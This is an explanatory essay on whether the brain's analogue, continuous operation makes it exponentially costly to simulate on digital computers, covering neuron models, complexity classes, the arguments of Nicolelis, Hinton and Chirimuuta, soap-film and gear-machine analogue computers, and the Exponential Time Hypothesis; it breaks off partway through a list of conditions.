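# The argument that the brain's analogue operation makes it costly to simulate on digital computers

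## What is analogue about the brain, and what would it mean to simulate it?

The human brain is a network of tens of billions of cells that affect one another through voltages, chemicals and brief electrical pulses. Many of these quantities vary smoothly, and all the cells work at once. A digital computer stores numbers with a finite number of digits and changes them in steps. Some scientists and writers conclude from this contrast that a digital computer would need enormous resources to imitate a brain, perhaps resources that grow exponentially, and a few conclude that it could not imitate one at all. Whether they are right depends largely on what "analogue", "simulate" and "exponentially" mean, and people on every side use all three words loosely.

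### Analogue and digital computation

In *Toward Analog Neural Computation*, the philosopher Corey Maley (2017) calls a representation analogue when a physical quantity rises and falls with the thing it represents, as the height of the column in a mercury thermometer does with temperature. This differs from how most people use the terms, with "analogue" meaning continuous and "digital" meaning discrete. To represent the number 345, a digital machine uses a string of digits (in practice the binary string 101011001), while an analogue machine uses 345 volts, or 345 teeth on a gear. Analogue computation is the manipulation of such quantities. For example, an analogue computer adds two numbers by adding two voltages, without carrying digits.

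This definition does not require smooth variation. Maley's example is an adding mechanism built from a gear between two toothed racks, which still works if the gear moves only in discrete steps. In *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020), he uses historical examples of discrete analogue machines to argue that the usual view, that analogue computation must be continuous, is "simply wrong".

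His definition fits the history of the machines well, but continuity still matters to how much computation a simulation needs. A gear that has turned 345 clicks represents a whole number, which a digital computer can copy exactly with nine bits. A voltage can take any value within a range, so a digital copy has to round it, and much of the argument about brains is about what that rounding does.

The integrator shows the contrast in a working circuit. It is an electronic component whose output voltage changes at a rate set by its input. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, use one to solve the equation

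dx/dt = −λx

which describes anything that decays in proportion to how much of it is left. They feed the output x back into the input through a component that multiplies it by λ (the integrator flips the sign by itself, which supplies the minus). Someone sets the starting voltage to 1 and lets go, and the voltage falls along the solution curve. The circuit executes no list of instructions. Their digital version is a short loop: compute the slope −λx, multiply it by a small time step of 0.01, add the result to x, repeat.

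In *Analog Computing for the 21st Century*, Ulmann (2023) explains that an analogue computer needs a separate component for every operation in a problem. A bigger problem therefore needs a bigger analogue computer but no more time, whereas a digital computer with enough memory can solve it by running for longer. Analogue components are also imprecise. Ulmann puts their typical resolution at one part in 1,000 to one part in 10,000, or roughly 10 to 13 bits, where n bits means that a quantity is known to within about one part in 2^n.

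Even digital chips run on continuous physics, so continuous physics alone does not make a machine analogue. A chip's voltages pass through every intermediate value on the way from 0 to 1. *From Analog to Digital Computing* (2022) describes how engineers suppress those values by building circuits that swing quickly to one extreme or the other, and by adding error correction for when heat disturbs a signal. The question for the brain is therefore whether its intermediate values affect what happens next.

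### What a neuron does

A neuron pumps charged atoms, or ions, across its outer membrane, which keeps the inside about 70 millivolts below the outside when the neuron is at rest. Protein pores called ion channels open and close, letting particular ions back through, which raises or lowers this membrane voltage. If the voltage reaches a threshold, sodium channels open in a chain reaction, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon.

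At the end of the axon the spike reaches a synapse, a tiny gap between two cells, where it usually triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. The size of this voltage change depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with use. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) describes short-lived changes in strength over tens of milliseconds. In lasting memory, the strength changes over far longer periods.

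A neuron's spikes look digital. Maley compares the spike to a smoke alarm, which does not get louder when there is more smoke, and quotes textbooks that treat all of a neuron's spikes as identical events. Membrane voltage and synaptic strength look analogue because both come in degrees.

Timing is harder to classify. Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital?*, distinguishes between being discrete in state and being discrete in time. A neuron that either fires or stays silent is discrete in state, but the time between its spikes can be any length. A digital chip's clock makes the exact moment of a voltage change irrelevant, whereas neurons have no such clock and some circuits depend on precise timing. For example, the auditory system locates a sound by comparing when signals arrive. Other neurons carry information in their firing rate. A neuron that fires faster as a joint bends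 further is a standard example of analogue representation in Maley's sense, even though each spike is all-or-none.

Spikes are less uniform than textbooks describe. Maley reviews experiments by Bialowas and colleagues in which the voltage of the sending neuron just before a spike changed the spike's effect. The closer the neuron had been to its threshold, the more strongly the spike acted on the next cell, and the less often the synapse failed to release any transmitter. Wider spikes also have larger effects than narrow ones. Some neurons communicate without spikes through gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections that pass a graded current.

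Philosophers have reached three different conclusions from much the same biology. Maley calls the brain an analogue computer. Eliasmith calls it digital at the level that explains thought, arguing that noise limits how finely a real signal can vary. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, calls it neither, because spikes are mostly all-or-none but do not form strings of digits. He nevertheless accepts Maley's main conclusion given Maley's definition, which suggests that this part of the dispute is mostly about words. Whichever label is used, the amount of computation a simulation needs depends on how finely it has to track the voltages, timings and strengths, and experimenters can measure the precision required.

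### The size of the brain

The standard estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later study of five older women gives 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the standard estimate. The disagreement hardly matters for estimating the resources a simulation would need, since the highest of these figures is less than twice the lowest.

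*Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* (2022) gives about 7,000 synapses for each neuron of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and a total of 150 trillion synapses. These figures imply about 21 billion neurons, so the total appears to cover the cortex alone. Direct counts exist for small pieces of tissue. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues.

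The brain runs on very little power. Ulmann uses the common figure of 20 watts, and *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (2013) gives about 15. Yet the brain uses roughly 20% of the body's resting energy while making up only 2% of its mass. According to *Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025), most of that energy goes to maintaining the ion gradients that spikes and synapses depend on.

### Simulating a neuron step by step

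To simulate a continuous system, a digital computer takes its present state, works out how fast each quantity is changing, moves every quantity forward by a small amount of time, and starts again. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest model in common use, is small enough to do by hand. It ignores the neuron's shape and its individual ion channels and keeps one number, the membrane voltage V, measured here in millivolts above its resting level:

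τ dV/dt = −V + RI

The term −V is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest as in the decay equation above. I is the incoming current, R is the membrane's electrical resistance, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V to zero.

This example uses round numbers for easy arithmetic: τ = 10 milliseconds, a steady input with RI = 20 millivolts, and a threshold of 10 millivolts. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, each step moves the voltage by 2/10, or 0.2, of the remaining distance to 20 millivolts.

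| Step | Distance to 20 mV | Change (distance × 0.2) | New V | Exact V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 ms | 20.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.63 |
| 2 to 4 ms | 16.00 | 3.20 | 7.20 | 6.59 |
| 4 to 6 ms | 12.80 | 2.56 | 9.76 | 9.02 |
| 6 to 8 ms | 10.24 | 2.05 | 11.81 | 11.01 |

At 8 milliseconds the simulated voltage is over the threshold, so the model fires and V returns to zero. The exact solution crosses the threshold at 6.93 milliseconds, so the simulated spike is about a millisecond late. This happens because the computer checks the voltage only every 2 milliseconds. A second error partly offsets the delay. The method approximates a curve with straight lines, so the simulated voltage runs ahead of the exact one at every step, and the straight-line path crosses the threshold early, at about 6.2 milliseconds. Smaller steps make the spike time more accurate. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds the spike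 comes at 6.9 milliseconds, after 69 steps, and with steps of 0.01 milliseconds it comes at 6.93, after 693.

Simulating a network works the same way, with the spikes of some neurons supplying the input current of others. More detailed models also run as a loop over time steps, but they add more numbers for each cell. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, for instance, describe how ion channels open and close, and other models split a neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage.

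### Exponential in what?

A simulation takes more time, hardware or energy than the thing it simulates. Whether this overhead is merely inconvenient or makes the simulation impractical often depends on how it grows with the size of the problem. A constant-factor overhead multiplies the resources needed by the same number at every size. A polynomial overhead grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square. An exponential overhead is multiplied by a fixed factor every time the size increases by a fixed amount.

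| Size of problem | Constant factor (100) | Polynomial (size squared) | Exponential (2 to the power of the size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 100 | 400 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 100 | 1,600 | about 1 trillion |
| 80 | 100 | 6,400 | about 1.2 × 10^24 |

Computer scientists' usual rule of thumb, that polynomial growth is manageable and exponential growth is hopeless, does not settle whether a particular computation is feasible. A constant factor of a trillion would rule out most projects even if growth were polynomial, and exponential growth is harmless if the quantity in the exponent stays small. Anyone who says that simulating a brain takes exponentially more computation therefore needs to specify that quantity, for which there are three serious candidates.

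One factor in how much computation a simulation needs is the number of neurons. In the step-by-step method, each time step needs one update for every neuron and at most one for every synapse. Doubling the number of neurons, with the same number of synapses on each, doubles the work. Even if every neuron connected to every other, doubling the neurons would only quadruple the work. The brain's parallelism does not change this. A computer that handles the neurons one after another reaches the same result as one that handles them all together, but later, with a delay at worst proportional to the number of updates.

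The intuition that brains must be exponentially hard may come from counting possibilities. If each of 86 billion neurons can either fire or stay silent, the number of possible patterns has about 26 billion digits. But a brain is in one of those patterns at any moment, and a simulation has to follow only that one. (Quantum systems are the known case where a simulator may have to keep track of vastly many possibilities together.)

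The second candidate is the length of time simulated. The number of steps also grows in proportion to this length, so two seconds take twice as many steps as one. But some systems amplify small errors, so a rounding error in the first second may grow into a different pattern of spikes later. A longer simulation might then need more precise numbers as well as more steps.

Bits of precision are the most interesting candidate, as the neuron above shows. It is simulated with Euler's method, whose error is roughly proportional to the time step. Each extra bit of precision halves the allowed error and so doubles the number of steps. The work therefore grows exponentially with the number of bits n, as 2^n, even in this model with a single variable.

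That exponential growth comes from the method, and better methods avoid it. With a standard fourth-order method, halving the time step doubles the work but cuts the error about sixteenfold, which adds four bits of precision. For smooth equations, programmers can keep raising the order as they need more precision, and the work then grows only polynomially with n. For this neuron, if the input is steady, a formula gives the exact voltage at any moment between spikes. It is harder to say whether the exponential can still be avoided in a system that keeps crossing thresholds and resetting.

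The difficulty of simulation also depends on how large n has to be. Storing a number to n bits of precision takes only n binary digits. If ten bits are enough to capture everything a neuron's voltage does, then even the inefficient 2^n method multiplies the computation by only about a thousand, and that factor is the same for a brain of any size, because n doesn't grow with the brain.

### Three targets for a simulation

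How much precision a simulation needs depends on its purpose. The most demanding target is the exact trajectory of one particular brain. Given that brain's state at noon, the simulation should produce every spike of the next hour at the moment the real brain does. A looser target is the brain's typical behaviour. The individual spikes may differ, but the firing patterns, memories, habits and reactions are ones that this brain could have produced. The first target is like forecasting the rain on a given afternoon, and the second is like getting a region's climate right. The loosest of the three targets is to match the brain's abilities by whatever method works.

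Zanichelli and colleagues make a related distinction but define their terms more narrowly. They reserve "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs, and use "emulation" for one that does so by reproducing the same internal causes, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A model can therefore imitate a person well on topics its training data covers and still fall well short of reproducing their typical behaviour. But an emulation doesn't have to reproduce every spike, because its builders choose a level of detail and leave out anything finer.

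The argument is much stronger for some of these targets than for others. Reproducing an exact trajectory may require many bits of precision for every voltage, especially if small errors grow. Reproducing typical behaviour can tolerate any error that disturbs the network no more than its own noise does. Matching the brain's abilities may not require simulating neurons at all, since a pocket calculator does long division better than any person without simulating any cells. A proof that exact trajectories take exponential computation would therefore not establish how much computation is needed to match the brain's abilities.

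## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Few of the people who make the argument write it out step by step. Assembled from their different versions, it goes roughly like this:

1. The quantities a brain works with, such as membrane voltages, synaptic strengths and the timing of spikes, vary continuously.
2. Their exact values matter to what the brain does.
3. The brain changes all of them at the same time.
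4. A digital computer has to round these quantities and update them one after another.
5. Therefore a digital computer can simulate a brain only at a prohibitive overhead.

Given what neurons do, it is fairly safe to say that the quantities are continuous and change together. Updating them one at a time only causes a delay, and modern chips perform many thousands of updates at once. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the exact values matter and how much computation it takes to approximate them with rounded ones. Someone could accept all four premises and still not reach the conclusion, because none of them includes an estimate of that computation.

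"Prohibitive" is also ambiguous. It can mean that simulation is impossible with any amount of computing, that the computation required grows exponentially, that it is greater by some large fixed factor, or that the simulation uses far more energy than a brain does. Faster computers and better chips can offset a fixed factor or reduce energy use, but they would help little with exponential growth and not at all if simulation is impossible.

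Another confusion is between two questions that the philosopher John Searle treats as different, "Is the brain a digital computer?" and "Can the operations of the brain be simulated on a digital computer?" A hurricane is not a digital computer, but forecasters simulate hurricanes on digital computers every year.

### Nicolelis and Cicurel: simulation is impossible

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel make the boldest version of the claim in their book *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). According to the Nicolelis Lab, the book refutes the possibility that any Turing machine will ever simulate the human brain. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and time. It can compute anything that a digital computer can, so if it cannot simulate a brain, no future supercomputer will either.

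*Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a blog post with references to the book, gives the reasoning in some detail. Nicolelis and Cicurel first distinguish Shannon information, which concerns symbols regardless of their meaning, from what they call Gödelian information, which can carry meaning. They hold that brains handle both and Turing machines only Shannon information.

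Nicolelis and Cicurel then propose that electromagnetic fields carry the brain's Gödelian information. Active neurons produce weak fields, and so do the bundles of nerve fibres that make up the brain's white matter, which they describe as a "biological coil". The fields combine across the brain and act back on the neurons. On this account, spikes are the digital part of the brain's processing and the fields are the analogue part, from which pain, sensation and consciousness arise. The information is part of the tissue, so it cannot be extracted as software and run elsewhere. Pacífico and Dantas (2023), in their review of the book, report the claim on which the conclusion depends, that neither the generation of the fields nor their effects are computable. Nicolelis and Cicurel conclude that the brain is a "hypercomputer", more powerful than any Turing machine.

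Some of the argument is reasonable. Neurons can influence one another through electric fields without firing, which is called ephaptic coupling. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields* describes this effect as long acknowledged but little known. Earl Miller and two colleagues at MIT's Picower Institute have proposed that the brain computes with travelling waves of electrical activity, which combine by interference and so do many calculations in parallel. But they argue that this makes the brain efficient, which is a much weaker claim than saying nobody could compute what the waves do.

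The trouble is the step from "analogue" to "non-computable". Electromagnetic fields obey known equations, and engineers solve those equations numerically whenever they design an antenna. Brain tissue is in one respect an easier case, because its signals are slow enough that the field at any moment depends almost entirely on the currents flowing at that moment. If the tissue conducts equally well everywhere, with conductivity σ, the voltage φ at a given point is

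φ = (1 / 4πσ) × Σ I_k / r_k

where I_k is the current from source k and r_k is its distance from the point. The magnetic field is a similar sum over currents. Real tissue is less uniform, which complicates the formula but does not make it non-computable.

If N neurons all affect one another through their fields, and each counts as a single source, a computer simulating them must add up about N² terms at every time step. For 86 billion neurons that is about 7 × 10^21 terms, an enormous number, but the overhead is still polynomial in N. Programmers can also treat a distant cluster of sources as one source, which reduces the number of terms to roughly N.

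In *Miguel Nicolelis*, an interview by The Mind of the Universe, Nicolelis says that digital processes "can approximate, but they cannot emulate analog processes". He is right in the strictest sense, because there are more real numbers than possible programs, so for most values that a voltage could take, no program prints all the digits. The same is true of the height of the mercury in a thermometer. A computer can still store any such value to n bits, so a proof of impossibility would have to show that the brain's behaviour depends on infinitely many of the digits, which the argument about fields does not show.

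Nicolelis gave the journalist Kathleen Miles several other reasons, including that evolution was a long series of random events that nobody could repeat, and that people cannot reverse-engineer something they did not build. But copying a product doesn't require repeating its history, since biologists synthesise genes that took millions of years to evolve.

Nicolelis also says that people misapply the Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. He says Church and Turing never meant it to cover the natural world. I think he's right about the original thesis, but this only removes one reason to believe that brains are computable, without giving any reason to believe that they aren't.

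Nicolelis's comparison with the weather and the stock market shows that some systems are hard to predict. If a simulation couldn't predict what someone will search for tomorrow, to use his example, it couldn't reproduce that person's exact trajectory, but it might still reproduce their typical behaviour.

Nicolelis and Cicurel offer 23 predictions that could falsify the theory, according to Danaylov (2015) in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*. For example, they expect the white-matter coils to stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Confirming this would be evidence that the fields matter to consciousness, but a computer might still be able to calculate the fields.

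Nicolelis still held this view in 2023, when he told the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* that intelligence results from millions of years of evolution, which binary code cannot compute (Teixeira, 2023, *IA não é inteligência e sim marketing para explorar trabalho humano*). Jeffrey Heninger reaches a similar conclusion from chaos and quantum effects, writing in AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* (2023) that whole brain emulation "seems impossible" on a classical computer.

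### Hinton: analogue hardware saves energy

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, accepts some of Nicolelis's premises but reaches a very different conclusion. Both think that what a brain has learned is tied to its particular tissue. Hinton, whose concern is energy, calls this "mortal computation".

An artificial neural network mostly multiplies signals by connection strengths, called weights, and adds up the results. An analogue circuit can do both through the physics of its components. If the signal is a voltage and the weight is a conductance, the current that flows is their product, and currents that meet on a wire add together. A digital chip has to compute each product through many operations on single bits, roughly 256 according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture Hinton gave at Queen's University.

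The figure of 256 matches the schoolbook method for multiplying two 16-bit numbers, which multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other (16 × 16 = 256). With 32 bits it would be 1,024. The overhead therefore grows as the square of the number of bits, but it is a constant factor at any given precision.

The drawback is that no two analogue circuits are quite alike. In the abstract for his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton proposes letting the learning process exploit these differences, so that the network adapts to the quirks of its own components. The weights it learns are then useless on any other device, so its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A newer machine can learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

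Digital machines avoid the problem because thousands of copies of one model can each train on different data and then average their weight changes, so that every copy benefits from what the others learned. People mostly have to share knowledge through language, and a sentence carries only about 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments. Digital networks can also learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. Hinton says it scales much better than any procedure yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology.

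In a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton recalls spending his last couple of years at Google looking for ways to run large language models on analogue hardware, using about 30 watts instead of something like a megawatt. "I never made it work", he says, and he came away with more appreciation for digital machines. A megawatt is about 33,000 times 30 watts, a large but fixed factor. This ratio also isn't the overhead of simulating a brain, because the megawatt machine would have been running a language model.

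A brain could perform mortal computation and still be possible to simulate. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, points out that Hinton's idea has two readings. A mortal computation might be an ordinary Turing computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or it might use properties of the hardware that take it beyond some of the constraints on a Turing machine. The argument that mortal computation saves energy holds on the first reading. On that reading, an engineer who measured the quirks of every component could include them in a digital simulation by adding a few numbers per component. The obstacle would be getting the measurements, which extra computing power would not provide.

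The measurements may not need to be perfect. In *Hinton*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) suggests scanning an analogue chip and then training the copy to imitate the original's outputs, including its mistakes. The copy would be inexact, but probably better than one made by imitation alone. Nobody has shown that this would work on a brain, which is far harder to scan.

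The energy saving Hinton describes also depends on precision. The National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2012) says that analogue computation uses less energy than digital when precision is low, and more when it is high. In *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), Rahul Sarpeshkar concluded that a mixture of the two, spread over many wires, uses resources most efficiently. He thinks this helps explain how the brain runs on what he estimates to be 12 watts.

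The main reason is noise. To halve random noise by averaging, a circuit needs four times as many independent readings, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times the energy, and four extra bits take about 256 times as much. The analogue machine's energy use therefore grows exponentially with the number of bits, while a digital machine only has to handle a few more digits.

The energy argument is hard to combine with the exponential one. Analogue hardware saves energy if the brain needs only a few bits of precision. But then a digital simulation also needs only a few bits, and even a method whose work grows as 2^n, where n is the number of bits, remains practical.

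### Chirimuuta: the brain depends on its material

In 2026 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta made a broader argument about resources in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. She asks whether anyone could feasibly reproduce what the brain does in a different material. She does not argue that the brain is an analogue computer, and she stays neutral on whether it computes at all.

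She calls a system's functionality practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for all the capacities researchers have found in the system, and that people could implement in a fundamentally different material with resources they could realistically have. Otherwise, it is practically medium dependent. An old mechanical integrator is practically medium independent because a rigid plastic disc would do the same job as its metal one. A word processor is medium independent in principle, but nobody could build a version of Charles Babbage's mechanical computer big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

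Chirimuuta thinks that no description of the brain both captures its capacities and is feasible to run on a digital computer. Artificial neural networks are feasible to run, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and so miss many of its capacities. A description that included the molecules might capture them, but it would take too much computation to run.

Chirimuuta expects the chemistry to matter for an evolutionary reason. Suppose someone sends signals with a forearm. If only two positions count, each signal carries one bit, but if the angle counts, it can carry more, depending on how many angles an observer can tell apart. The angle code is also harder to transfer to an object that bends differently. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so Chirimuuta argues that evolution must have favoured codes that exploit whatever their material can do. Digital engineers give up most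 of that capacity so that their machines can be programmed. They also use energy to keep the unused properties from interfering, for example by running fans so that heat doesn't disturb the voltages.

I find this convincing as an explanation of why brains need so few resources to run, but less convincing as an argument that simulating them is infeasible. The arm example shows that a digital code needs more hardware, but not exponentially more. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 angles, one arm carries ten bits, as do ten arms with two positions each. Doubling the number of distinguishable angles requires only one more two-position arm.

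Simulating the brain's chemistry would take far more computation than storing a few extra bits. Chirimuuta says that existing simulations of biochemistry are too demanding to scale up to a single neural circuit, and she may be right that a whole brain is out of reach. But if a program uses measured reaction rates and tracks individual reactions, its work grows in proportion to the number of reactions, so the chemistry adds only a constant factor. That factor could be hopelessly large, depending on how much of the chemistry a simulation needs.

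Evolution's tendency to economize doesn't settle how much biological detail matters. Brains keep working while their proteins wear out and get replaced, so at least some molecular detail cannot matter much. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how far a model can simplify, and cites work on mouse visual cortex by Arkhipov and colleagues (2018), in which an extremely simplified model performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

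She also distinguishes her approach from complexity analysis, which measures how an algorithm's resource needs grow in any medium. She leaves it to future work to estimate whether the barrier is today's energy supply or something on a cosmic scale. The only comparison she quotes is between the brain's 17 watts and the 2 megawatts or so used by a large computing cluster. Her source describes the gap as "up to six orders of magnitude", but the two figures differ by a factor of about 120,000, or five orders of magnitude. The cluster isn't simulating a brain, so that factor doesn't measure the overhead of simulating one.

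### The versions side by side

None of these three arguments shows that the computing required grows exponentially. The best support for exponential growth comes from a theorem about complexity blowup, in which a system turns an easily computed input into an output that no polynomial-time method can compute to n bits. Other writers, such as the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, estimate how many operations a brain performs and get a large but fixed amount of computing.

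| Version | Who holds it | Overhead claimed | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain's fields are non-computable | Nicolelis and Cicurel | No amount of computing is enough | A brain process that no computable equation can approximate |
| Chaos and quantum effects rule out emulation | Heninger | Impossible on a classical computer | Whether microscopic disturbances change typical behaviour or only the exact trajectory |
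| Exact outputs are hard to compute | Anyone who applies the complexity-blowup theorem to brains | More than polynomial in the bits of precision | How many bits neurons actually use |
| The brain performs a vast number of operations | Dettmers | A large fixed amount of computing | Which biological details a simulation can leave out |
| Mortal computation | Hinton | More energy, by a constant factor at a given precision | Analogue and digital chips running the same network equally accurately |
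| Practical medium dependence | Chirimuuta | More energy and material, by an unstated amount | The cost of simulating one circuit's chemistry, and what simpler models of it get wrong |

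## Can an analogue machine be exponentially faster than a digital one?

If any analogue machine were exponentially faster than digital computers, it would be easier to believe that the brain is too. People have proposed several such machines, the simplest of which uses soapy water.

### Soap films

Eliasmith reports an argument, which he traces to Uhr (1994), that the molecular forces in a soap bubble are too complex for a digital computer to work out in a reasonable time, though the bubble resolves them almost at once. On this view, analogue computation is sometimes more efficient, and since evolution tends to produce efficient systems, the brain is probably analogue as well.

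A popular version of this argument uses a problem that computer scientists know to be hard, which is finding the shortest network of straight lines that connects a set of points on a flat surface. This network, called a Steiner tree, can include extra junctions where they make it shorter. For three towns that are each 100 kilometres from the other two, two straight roads take 200 kilometres, but three roads that meet in the middle take only about 173. According to folklore, if someone dips two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water, the film that forms between the pegs is the shortest network.

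Computer scientists use two classes of problems to describe how hard this is. P contains the problems that a digital computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

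Finding the shortest network is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Bringsjord and Taylor, in *P=NP* (2004), argue that P = NP because soap films solve this problem in polynomial time and obey classical physics, which a digital computer can simulate with polynomial overhead. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks P ≠ NP has to reject one of them. Someone who thinks analogue machines can be exponentially faster than digital ones would reject the premise about simulation.

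In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested the claim that soap film finds the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. He placed three to seven copper pegs between two glass plates and dipped them in soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually found the shortest network, but not always, and it did worse with more pegs. Dipping the same layout twice could give different networks, some of which didn't connect all the pegs. Even with four or five pegs, the film sometimes took about ten seconds to settle.

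Only one person ran this experiment, using a tub, but there is also a good reason to expect the result. A film shrinks until no small change would make it shorter. A much shorter network may exist, but the film would have to stretch before it could reach it, just as a rock in a mountain crevice would have to roll uphill before it could reach the valley. A program that keeps making small improvements to a network gets stuck in the same way. The program doesn't have to simulate the film's molecules. Even if it did, the work would grow roughly in proportion to the number of molecules, which is a huge overhead but not an exponential one.

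### A computer made of gears

In *The Complexity of Analog Computation* (1986), Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson proposed what they called the Strong Church's Thesis, under which a digital computer can simulate any finite analogue computer in time that is at most a polynomial function of the resources the analogue computer uses. Computer scientists now usually call this the extended Church–Turing thesis and apply it to any realistic physical computer. Quantum computers, which the paper left out, are its likely exception.

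"Resources" has to include more than time. A machine might finish quickly but need an exponentially large force or electric current, so Vergis and colleagues also count its size, mass and energy, and the largest values its physical quantities reach.

By this standard, analogue machines can be exponentially worse than digital ones. A machine that represents whole numbers as lengths, with one millimetre per unit, would need a ruler 1.1 million kilometres long to represent every 40-bit number. Finer marks would shorten the ruler but require telling apart almost identical lengths. A digital computer can compare two 40-bit numbers by checking 40 pairs of digits.

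Vergis and colleagues chose 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem without large numbers, to give the analogue machine a fair chance. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition has three options, such as "X₁ is true, or X₃ is false, or X₇ is true". With 10 variables there are 1,024 assignments to try, and with 100 there are about 10^30.

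Their machine, which exists only as a design, represents quantities as the angles of shafts. Gears multiply an angle by a constant, and differentials, which cars use to let their wheels turn at different speeds, add two angles. Smoothly shaped cams compute squares.

Each variable has two shafts, one for "true" and one for "false". The mechanism stops both from turning forwards together, and one can turn forwards by 3 degrees only if the other turns back by at least 1 degree. For each condition, differentials add the angles of the shafts for its three options, and a master shaft can turn no further than the smallest of these totals. If an assignment meets only one of a condition's options, the total can be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 degree, so that condition leaves the master shaft room to turn. If the assignment meets none, the total is −3 degrees and the master shaft can't turn forwards.

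To solve a problem, someone sets every shaft to zero and pushes the master shaft forwards. If some assignment meets every condition, the shafts can move together and the master shaft turns. Otherwise it jams. The number of parts grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so with perfectly accurate parts the machine would apparently solve 3-SAT with one push.

But if it did so with polynomial resources, and the extended Church–Turing thesis is true, a digital computer could simulate the machine and solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Vergis and colleagues conclude that if P ≠ NP, the machine must need more than polynomial resources. They also have to assume that the shafts move whenever some permitted movement would let the master shaft turn. They don't establish which resource would exceed a polynomial limit, but one of their guesses is that, with a limited push,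 the machine would take exponentially long to move.

The argument assumes the thesis, so it won't persuade someone who doubts it. But it does show that a doubter may have to accept that a box of gears could efficiently solve every problem in NP. Anyone who finds that implausible has some reason to believe the thesis, though a proof for particular kinds of machine would be better evidence.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

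Vergis and colleagues say the gear machine needs "exponential" resources, but they use the word for anything that grows faster than every polynomial. For a long time the difference seemed unimportant, because many computer scientists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant.

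On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the hypothesis (The New York Times, "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science", 2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Here 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

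So 3-SAT no longer needs exponential time, but it may still need more than polynomial time. The function 2^√n, for example, grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. At n = 10,000 it is about 10^30, while n² is 100 million and 2^n has more than 3,000 digits. (This is only an illustration of the gap, not the running time of the new algorithm.)

The 1986 argument depends only on P ≠ NP, which is still an open question, so it still stands. But its conclusion is now weaker than the word "exponential" suggests, because there is no longer a good reason to think that the gears need 2^(cn) of any resource. The refutation also means that a machine that solved 3-SAT in polynomial time would not be exponentially faster than the best digital method, because that method doesn't take exponential time.

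### Machines that a digital computer can keep up with

Vergis and colleagues also proved their thesis for one broad class of machines, using Euler's method, the step-by-step procedure from the neuron example. The proof has several conditions:

- The machine is deterministic and follows an equation dy/dt = f(y, t), where y stands for all its changing quantities and f uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.
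- When two states differ by some amount, their rates of change differ by at most λ times that amount. The number λ is called a Lipschitz constant.
- The quantities vary smoothly. R, the largest value that their second derivative reaches, measures how sharply they bend and counts as a resource.
- The machine runs for a fixed time T, and its user reads the output to within a fixed error ε.

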